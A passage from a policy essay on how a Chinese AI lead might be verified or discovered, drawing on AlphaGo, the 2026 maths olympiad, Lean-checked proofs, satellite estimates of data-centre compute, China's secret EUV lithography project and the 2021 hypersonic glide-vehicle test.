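Rules agreed in advance could remove many of these doubts. The testers would write new tasks after every developer had submitted a final version of its model, with American and Chinese experts contributing equal shares. They would choose tasks that a computer can mark, such as programs that must run correctly, because human judges can be partial and so can AI ones. (On one of the benchmarks in the K3 announcement, Moonshot used Google's Gemini as the judge.)

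The testers would keep the tasks secret until the results were in, then publish them. To prove that nobody had swapped any, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the task file before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one character of the file would change the code.

The American and British institutes' joint examination of K3, a week after its release, is a partial model for joint testing. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that K3's overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and that the simulated company network K3 attacked had no active defenders. Britain is also a close American ally, so Beijing would have little reason to accept the pair as neutral. A Chinese institute and one from a country close to neither side would have to run the same tasks,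 and each institute would submit its results before seeing the others'. If the American and Chinese testers then produced the same ranking, anyone disputing it would have to explain how both had made the same mistake.

Equal computing budgets are hard to define. Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting, and thezvi thinks it typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol would on similar tests. A limit on tokens would therefore favour the American models. A limit on spending could favour K3, because at July 2026 prices $150 bought ten million output tokens from K3 but only three million from Fable. The fairest solution is to test every model at several budgets, in both tokens and dollars, and publish all the scores. A lead at every budget would be very hard to dispute.

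A lead can also be disputed if it rests on too few tasks or attempts. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American model completed it in seven. Ten attempts are enough to distinguish one success from seven, but not five from seven. If one model solves 55 percent of its tasks and another solves 60 percent, each must be tested on about 750 tasks for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. A one-point lead near the middle of the scale, like several of K3's over Fable, would require more than 19,000 tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but confirming a small lead would still require a large test, and preferably a second one some weeks later with new tasks.

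Access to the American models is the main practical obstacle. Anyone can copy an open-weight Chinese model to a laboratory in another country, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and would be very unlikely to send them to an institute in Beijing. Chinese testers would have to use a service run by the companies or by a host that both sides trusted. The companies would also have to enter their strongest models, or American officials could say after a defeat that a better one was still unreleased. Either government could refuse to take part, and would have more reason to if it expected to lose.

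## Public matches, contests and proofs that anyone can check

Some achievements can be verified without trusting a tester. The rules determine who won a public board game, and anyone with a large enough computer can now check a mathematical proof that no human could read. The best-known public match involving AI shocked China, not the United States.

### AlphaGo in Seoul and Wuzhen

Go is an ancient Chinese board game played with black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

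Nobody had to take Google's word for either result, because strong players everywhere could follow the moves and judge them. Google also could not have had a stronger human player secretly choosing the program's moves, since none existed.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol. DeepMind put the worldwide audience at over 200 million, so Lee's figure may be too high. Lee's account of the second match, in TVO's *China's Sputnik moment*, describes the 19-year-old Ke Jie slumped in a chair and rubbing his temples. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of the match, so few people in China could have seen this as it happened.

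Less than eight weeks after the last game, the State Council, China's cabinet, released *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan called for China to catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020 and become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to grow tenfold in about three years, to 150 billion yuan. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, the plan also covers subjects including voice recognition, court documents, Arctic robots and military security.

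### Did the matches cause the plan?

The South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* calls Ke Jie's defeat a "Sputnik-like moment" that spurred China into a state-directed effort to catch up. The direct evidence for this is limited to the accounts of two unnamed professors who had advised the government. Quartz reports that they told the *New York Times* the Go defeats played a role in the plan, which is a much weaker claim than saying the defeats caused it.

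The Ke Jie match is unlikely to have started the process. It ended on 27 May and the State Council completed the plan on 8 July, which left only six weeks to write a national strategy with industrial targets and get it through the ministries. Lee Sedol's defeat in Seoul is a better candidate, because it came 16 months before the plan. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) describes two years of growing policy support for AI, which would have begun at about the time of that defeat.

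But the State Council had already named AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) says Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) points out that enthusiasm for AI was then worldwide. Ding adds that Chinese planners used American AI strategy as a reference point, and the Obama White House had published AI strategy documents in October 2016.

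China would probably have produced an AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a later or less ambitious one. The matches gave officials who already wanted a plan an example that people across the country understood. Sputnik was useful to the American armed services and Senator Johnson in much the same way.

A loss at Go threatens nobody, so the Chinese planners had to explain why it mattered. DigiChina's *Full Translation* of the plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition that the leading developed countries treat as a way to protect their national security. Chinese officials accepted this argument, which they were already inclined to believe.

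### Perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and must write out full proofs. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 of the 42 points. In July 2026, when Shanghai hosted the contest, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 42. Xiaohongshu runs the social media app RedNote. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of a family of three and still in testing.

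The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to answer by a deadline, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Huawei took part at the organisers' invitation, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its perfect score in a statement quoted in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly forbade human help, but graders who can check that a proof is correct cannot tell from the text whether a person or an AI wrote it.

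American systems appear to have done equally well. Deedy Das, a partner at the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that all four scored 42. The test was informal, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the result is plausible because American models had already come within one problem of a perfect score in 2025.

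Officials in Washington were focused on Kimi K3 that week, and neither the threat of sanctions nor the charge of copying was a response to the olympiad. No American company lost a customer because of a perfect olympiad score, but K3 competed with American products on price and quality.

The score was also weak evidence of a lead. A contest with a maximum score cannot separate systems that both reach it, even if one could have solved much harder problems. A Go match has no such ceiling, because the stronger player can keep winning. Six problems are also a small sample. If a system has a 90 percent chance of solving each problem, and the chances are independent, its probability of a perfect paper is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, so two equally able systems could easily get different scores.

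The result also did not suggest any danger. Seven of the 666 human contestants, all of them under 20, also had perfect scores. 钟 (2026) explains in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei had entered a system built for the contest instead of a general-purpose model. An American official could reasonably conclude that both China and the United States had excellent mathematical software.

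### How a computer checks a proof

A famous unsolved problem has no maximum score, and whoever solves it first keeps that distinction permanently. Until recently, though, experts could take months or years to agree that a long proof was correct. Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical reasoning, have removed most of that delay. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

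In Lean, both a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language that leaves no room for interpretation. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and note that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A human reader accepts this at a glance, but the kernel must check each substitution and each use of the rules of arithmetic, and it rejects the whole proof if one step fails.

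Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one this way is mechanical, so it doesn't matter whether the author is honest, or is a person or a machine. AI has also made formal proofs much quicker to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

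Mistakes can still occur outside the kernel. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement mean what the author says it means? Does the code run through Lean without errors? Does it prove exactly that statement? Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the problem of meaning with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean code that seem to state the theorem are false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it and the author can then announce something stronger. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean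 code in October 2026, the code for about 38 does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, released without a readable paper. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months.

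That day, The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported that no outside expert had yet reviewed the proof. By the following afternoon, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they answered each of Buzzard's questions. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people ran the code and got identical output. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem was the one stated in Mathlib, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The checkers worked on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

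Another proof released the same day shows how much difference this made. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician had been reading for months. People using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory took longer to accept. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October 2026 and gave its material to five outside experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still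 checking that OpenAI's definitions matched the standard ones.

In a later statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed, and criticised the company for not properly crediting the earlier work on which the construction rests. Most of the month went on deciding what the proof proved, since a computer had already settled whether it was valid. For the Riemann hypothesis, that question was settled in advance with a formal statement in Mathlib.

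### If a Chinese laboratory had been first

Both proofs came from American companies. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had released the Riemann proof, American mathematicians could have confirmed it just as quickly with the same checks, without trusting the company or the Chinese government. The proof would have met the conditions of being observable and hard to fake better than Sputnik did, since the only figure for the satellite's weight came from the Soviets. Nobody could have said that the model had memorised the proof or copied it from an American rival's model, because no earlier proof existed.

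However, checking a proof confirms the theorem without showing who or what found the proof. American officials who suspected Moonshot of using Claude through fake accounts could suspect that Claude had found the proof too. They could also ask how much human experts had contributed. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the results OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt, as Torres notes, citing *Quanta Magazine*. A Chinese developer could answer both doubts by publishing the model's weights and letting outsiders set it new problems.

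The lead might also be very short. In September 2026 Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem four days before OpenAI announced a result on the equations of fluid flow. When results arrive that close together, a laboratory can be first by a week, and lasting credit for the proof would make its lead look larger than it was. A Chinese proof would be much stronger evidence of a lead if American laboratories tried for several months to match it and failed.

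The condition on danger is the hardest to meet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once told a reporter that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". Yet after running Alpöge's code, he called the proof a human triumph and said it was a day for celebration, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Americans might have been less cheerful about a Chinese proof. But DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's result, presents it mainly as an answer to a question left open by the Chinese-born physicist Chen-Ning Yang, not as a threat from a rival country.

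Anyone raising the alarm would have to argue that a system able to reason correctly over millions of steps could also design weapons, break codes or speed up AI research, and that the Chinese state would use it for these purposes. This is plausible, but sceptics could reply that Chinese models have been very uneven, with Kimi K3.1 Pro excellent at programming and poor at physics. In 1957 the military threat was much easier to infer from the satellite, because the same rocket could carry a warhead.

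A different mathematical feat could itself pose a security threat. Many websites rely on encryption that is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a number about 617 digits long. If a Chinese laboratory published the factors of such a number, chosen by someone else, anyone could check them on a laptop by multiplying them. American officials would understand why that mattered without a mathematician's help. But the laboratory might have used a quantum computer, so the feat would prove a Chinese lead in AI only if the laboratory also revealed its method.

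## The discovery of a secret Chinese AI programme

If the Chinese government kept a powerful AI system secret, the system would shock Americans only if someone else found it and persuaded others that it was real. The first Soviet atomic bomb became public this way. The Soviet Union tested it in secret on 29 August 1949, and President Harry Truman revealed the test to the world.

### The Soviet bomb test of 1949

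By the spring of 1949, American weather planes routinely carried filters to catch the radioactive dust that an open-air atomic explosion scatters. On 3 September, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back filters with radioactive traces. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and according to Burr's (2009) history, which is based on declassified documents, natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

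American scientists had to rule out another false alarm. The Air Force collected more samples and alerted Britain, which sent up its own planes. Tracerlab, a private contractor, analysed the debris, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed a separate sample. Both found fission products, the remains of split atoms, and Los Alamos put their age at probably a month or less. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) describes how the Navy extracted further evidence from rainwater. The debris also showed that the bomb contained plutonium.

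The result was hard to accept because the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman was very sceptical, according to HistoryCentral. Leading experts, including Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed the evidence and supported the Air Force's conclusion. CIA analysts who had little contact with this work repeated the 1953 forecast three days before Truman's announcement.

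Several laboratories could examine dust from the same explosion and compare results, so nobody had to trust an informant. That was fortunate, because American agencies had no spies with direct knowledge of the Soviet project (Cabinet, 2009).

On 23 September Truman announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." but gave neither the date nor the method of detection. The White House wanted to forestall a triumphant announcement from Moscow, according to History News Network. But Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test quiet, to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its weapons work. Their reply did not admit to a test, but it suggested that they had possessed the bomb since 1947.

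Ordinary Americans could not examine the filters, so they had to take Truman's word. The Soviet reply made him much easier to believe, because both governments now agreed on the main point, that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

The United States had first used atomic bombs four years earlier, so the test did not put the Soviets ahead. Burr nevertheless counts it among the causes of NSC 68, a classified report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. A rival that catches up years earlier than expected can therefore alarm a government without taking the lead, although NSC 68 was a report rather than a new institution.

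### What a large AI effort leaves to observe

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and outsiders can look for signs of this work. The trained model itself is a computer file and leaves no physical debris to detect.

| Trace | How outsiders might observe it | How a government might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales figures, customs records | Smuggling, resale through other companies |
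| Electricity | Substations and generators in satellite images, grid data | Its own power supply, control of the grid data |
| Buildings | Satellite images of construction | Underground halls, existing factories |
| Cooling | Cooling towers and chillers on roofs, infrared images | A host site that already gives off a lot of heat |
| Purchases | Permits and suppliers' documents | Orders placed by unrelated companies |
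| Staff | Changes of employer, informants | False names, small teams |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that even if a data centre's chips are untraceable, purchases of the many other specialised components it needs can reveal the site.

Satellite images of a data centre are most useful during construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show roughly how many rows of equipment a hall will hold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study also used images to check a developer's announcement in April 2025 that the steel structures of its data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete. An image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. A completed data centre changes much less from one image to the next, and satellite images cannot show the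 chips inside.

Finding out who bought chips is much easier than finding out where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of all the chips to specific data centres.

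A secret project can run in a data centre that outsiders already know about. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Companies rent computing power from one another, sometimes under secret contracts, and a Chinese ministry could do the same.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

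The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). It was written for Epoch AI and uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

Cottier and Bye first examined the roofs. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so its buildings probably do not contain powerful AI chips. For the four buildings in the other two zones, they used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and therefore how much electricity its computers could use. Their estimate for all four buildings was 286 megawatts.

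They then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which means they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

Finally, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming that the company installs chips four months after selling them. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Analysts usually measure such totals in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Horinger had 81,000, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

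The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined closely are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The method works well at Horinger partly because Huawei is not hiding the campus and its own documents describe the servers. At a secret site, analysts would have to guess the type of chip, and a wrong guess could make their estimate of computing power badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the computers now running at Horinger use 170 megawatts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists an Nvidia B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, with the computing power of 18 H100s. If the same buildings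 were filled with smuggled B200s, the roofs would look the same, but 170 megawatts would run about 214,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the estimate for the campus.

### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program recognised every site above that size and missed those below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same type of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government did try to hide a site, outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

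Parshall calculates that a cluster in that range, with about 20,000 H100s running constantly for two years, could train a model using 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Two proposed international agreements would ban training above that limit. The cluster would use 32 megawatts and need about 5,000 square metres. In the United States, about fifty industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use so much electricity that a load of this size might go unnoticed. China probably has more such sites because its heavy industry is larger.

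A state might not need the grid to power a secret AI programme. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

A developer can also spread the work over many small sites, each of which trains a full copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall finds that a site with only 16 H100s uses as much power as about 20 American households, so an electricity company could usually spot one that had its own meter. In British Columbia, the power company found illegal cannabis farms that used similar amounts of power by comparing the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount customers' meters recorded. This cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent. But the method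 needs the grid operator's help, and China's grid operators belong to the state that would be hiding the programme.

A hidden cluster would have far less computing power than the publicly known American ones. Colossus 2 has more than 50 times the capacity of Parshall's 20,000 chips and could do in about two weeks what they would do in two years. A secret Chinese programme with 20,000 chips could not take the lead through computing power alone.

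### A lead through better methods

All these signs measure computing power, and a developer with better algorithms can build an equally capable model with less of it. A simple approximation is:

effective computing power = physical computing power × efficiency of the algorithms

Parshall uses a current growth rate of about threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory using all of Horinger would need algorithms 14 times as efficient to match one using all of Colossus 2. At threefold a year, that takes ln 14 / ln 3, or about 2.4 years of progress. That would be an enormous lead for a laboratory to keep secret, but satellite images would not reveal it.

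Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that limited access to chips had made efficiency central to Chinese companies' research. DeepSeek developed and published a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, and Z.ai adopted it. A secret lead would last only if the laboratory stopped publishing and kept its staff, and if nobody else had the same idea.

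Huw Roberts describes a bigger change, in which China suddenly takes the lead through a different type of AI, such as brain-inspired systems. He wrote in the RUSI commentary that China's national and city governments were already supporting work on such approaches. Analysts searching for giant data centres might not notice if this work succeeded, because nobody knows how much computing power such a system would need.

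Roberts was unsure whether these approaches would succeed. In early 2025 he also saw signs that gains from larger models were levelling off, but rapid progress since then has weakened that part of the argument. His scenario remains possible, but there is no public sign that a Chinese laboratory is close to it.

A breakthrough of this kind would probably come to light through its results or a human source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues for relying more on human sources. It predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also flood the world with noise and disinformation. An informant in a Chinese laboratory could describe an AI system's abilities that satellites cannot detect. Officials would then have to decide whether the informant was honest and whether the system's developers had overrated it.

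### The secret lithography machine in Shenzhen

China recently kept a large technical project secret until informants exposed it. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* revealed that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. EUV machines use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to China.

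Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had copied the company's technology, as quoted in TelecomLive's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. Some worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), and the team used parts from older ASML machines. A Communist Party commission under Ding Xuexiang oversaw the effort, and about 100 recent graduates worked on reverse-engineering parts, according to Ground News' *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*.

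The team had finished the prototype in early 2025, so it stayed out of the news for most of a year. That April, ASML's chief executive still said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about usable machines, because the prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, and Chinese manufacturers struggled to match the precise optics that ASML buys from Carl Zeiss in Germany. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

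The story soon became part of the American debate, and Chan cited the prototype in his testimony four months later, cautioning that commercial use was probably years away. James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still made no chips as of August 2026, and that Chinese makers of an older type of lithography machine were aiming for five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

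By October Chinese companies were talking openly about the technology. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A Shanghai start-up then showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production.

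The disclosure is not known to have led to any new American institution. Reuters had found a secret attempt to catch up with a Dutch company, but the machine could not yet do what it was built to do, and outsiders could not inspect it. A report that a secret Chinese AI model had overtaken every American one would be more alarming, but many readers would wait for confirmation if the report also relied on two unnamed people.

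### Is there a secret drive for human-level AI?

The case for a secret programme is mostly circumstantial. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests one possible site, a guarded complex of about 1,500 acres with indications of underground construction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The complex could hold a huge data centre, and its official purpose would explain the security. But the article offers no public evidence that it holds one, and a new military headquarters would also need guards and bunkers.

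Some Chinese AI companies have very ambitious aims. *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026). In November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. These statements show that Chinese companies and officials take very advanced AI seriously, but they are public and don't mention a central programme to build it.

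Chan testified that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to use AI as a practical tool in factories, hospitals, schools and government. The national AI plan of 2017 and the later "AI Plus" initiative both have this purpose. VandeHei (2026) likewise found in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials were focused on domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The one "Manhattan Project-like program" Chan described is meant to make China's chip industry self-sufficient.

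The spending he cited is also hard to reconcile with an all-out race to AGI. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Published policy is weak evidence about a secret programme, because such a programme would not appear in it. The shortage of chips is stronger evidence against one. Every chip in a hidden cluster is one that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot cannot use, and a large diversion would slow the companies that keep China close to the frontier. The lithography project shows that Beijing can organise secret work on a large scale, but China had announced that project's goal years before and kept only its progress secret.

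On the public evidence, China is unlikely to have a centralised programme to build human-level AI on the scale of the leading American companies' efforts, but a smaller one is harder to rule out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who has it, and expresses the hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

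### Evidence that agencies cannot publish

Suppose an engineer in a Chinese laboratory told the CIA about a secret model that could do something important that no American model could. If only a few dozen people had seen the test results, publishing them could expose the engineer. The CIA would have evidence of a Chinese lead, but the lead would not count as demonstrated without public evidence.

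The president could announce the conclusion and keep the evidence secret, as Truman did with the Soviet bomb. But Truman had physical samples that several laboratories and an ally had examined, and Moscow did not deny having the bomb. Beijing would probably deny having the model. In a smaller test of this approach, Michael Kratsios relied on unpublished government information to accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Beijing rejected the charge for lack of evidence. Americans might more readily believe an admission that their own country was behind, particularly from a president who had told them it was leading "by a lot".

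Agencies can also release part of what they know. The *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, by SCSP, an American technology and national security group, recommends "strategic declassification" with precautions to protect sources. It adds that outside researchers are ahead of the agencies on some subjects, including Chinese chip production, so officials could sometimes point to public research that supports a secret finding.

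Commercial satellite images could be part of that research. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* describes how private analysts used them to expose Chinese missile sites, so that neither government controlled the timing of the disclosure. Some analysts, however, suspected that Beijing had wanted the sites to be seen. Images of a data centre would also not show what its models could do.

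The closest equivalent to the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet bomb test in 1949 would be a copy of the model. If American spies obtained the weights, CAISI, UK AISI and a few companies could each test the model and compare results. A panel of respected experts with security clearances could then vouch for the conclusion, as Bush and Oppenheimer did in 1949, though the public would still have to trust them. Publishing the weights would let anyone check, but it would also reveal the theft, give everyone a powerful model and allow Beijing to say that an American company had made it.

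Officials might not need public proof to act. A president can create a task force by order, and Congress can fund secret programmes after closed briefings. The Air Force office that detected the Soviet test was so secret that only people with a high clearance knew what it did. A civilian agency on the scale of NASA would be much harder to create this way, because members of Congress would have to explain to voters why the country needed it.

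## Weapons tests and cyberattack tests as proof of a lead

A weapon in flight is harder to hide than a computer file, and foreign governments watch for it. In October 2021 America's most senior general said a Chinese weapons test had come very close to a "Sputnik moment". This is the closest recent example of Americans comparing a Chinese military feat to Sputnik, but the US government founded no new agency in response.

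### The glide vehicle that circled the Earth

On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket carrying a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered craft that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can steer in flight. The Pentagon later said that the vehicle had flown around the world and come down in China, narrowly missing its target. According to the passage quoted in TWZ's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*, it covered about 40,000 kilometres in 100 minutes or more. Its average speed was therefore at most about 6.7 kilometres per second, not far below that of a satellite.

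The launch method dated from the 1960s, when the Soviet Union developed a "fractional orbital bombardment system", built to send a warhead into low orbit and then bring it down on a target. The Soviet Union deployed the system in the 1970s. Such a weapon can approach the United States over the South Pole, while American warning systems are mainly designed to detect missiles from the north. China had added a vehicle that could manoeuvre after leaving orbit.

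The public learned of the test almost twelve weeks later, when the *Financial Times* reported it on 16 October. The newspaper cited five unnamed people and said the test had "caught U.S. intelligence by surprise" (Reuters, *China denies report of hypersonic missile test, says tested space vehicle*, 2021). Its first article put the launch in August (AFP, *China tested new space capability with hypersonic missile*, 2021), but four days later the newspaper described two tests, on 27 July and 13 August. In November it added that the glide vehicle had released a projectile in flight (Bugos, *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, 2022).

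American officials had hinted at the test before the *Financial Times* reported it. In August General Glen VanHerck, who ran the air defence of North America, told a conference that China had "recently demonstrated very advanced hypersonic glide vehicle capabilities". In September the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, spoke of China's potential for global strikes from space. TWZ's *China Tested A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System* quotes both remarks. After the article appeared in the *Financial Times*, Kendall said he had only meant to describe what was feasible.

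China denied that it had tested a weapon. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on October 18, 2021* (2021) records Zhao calling it a routine test of a reusable spacecraft that would make space travel cheaper, and repeating that it was a spacecraft when a reporter asked whether it was the missile in the newspaper. But the blog Dongfang Hour points out that the Chinese response concerned a launch on 16 July, eleven days before the flight the Americans described, so Zhao may have told the truth about one launch and left out the other. Ordinary readers couldn't settle the matter because they had only China's denial and the claims of unnamed officials.

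### "Very close" to a Sputnik moment

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed China's hypersonic weapon test in a television interview on 27 October. He said he had seen the phrase "Sputnik moment" in the newspapers and did not know whether the test was quite that, but he thought it was "very close to that" (Janes, *China tests hypersonic weapon, US JCS chairman confirms*).

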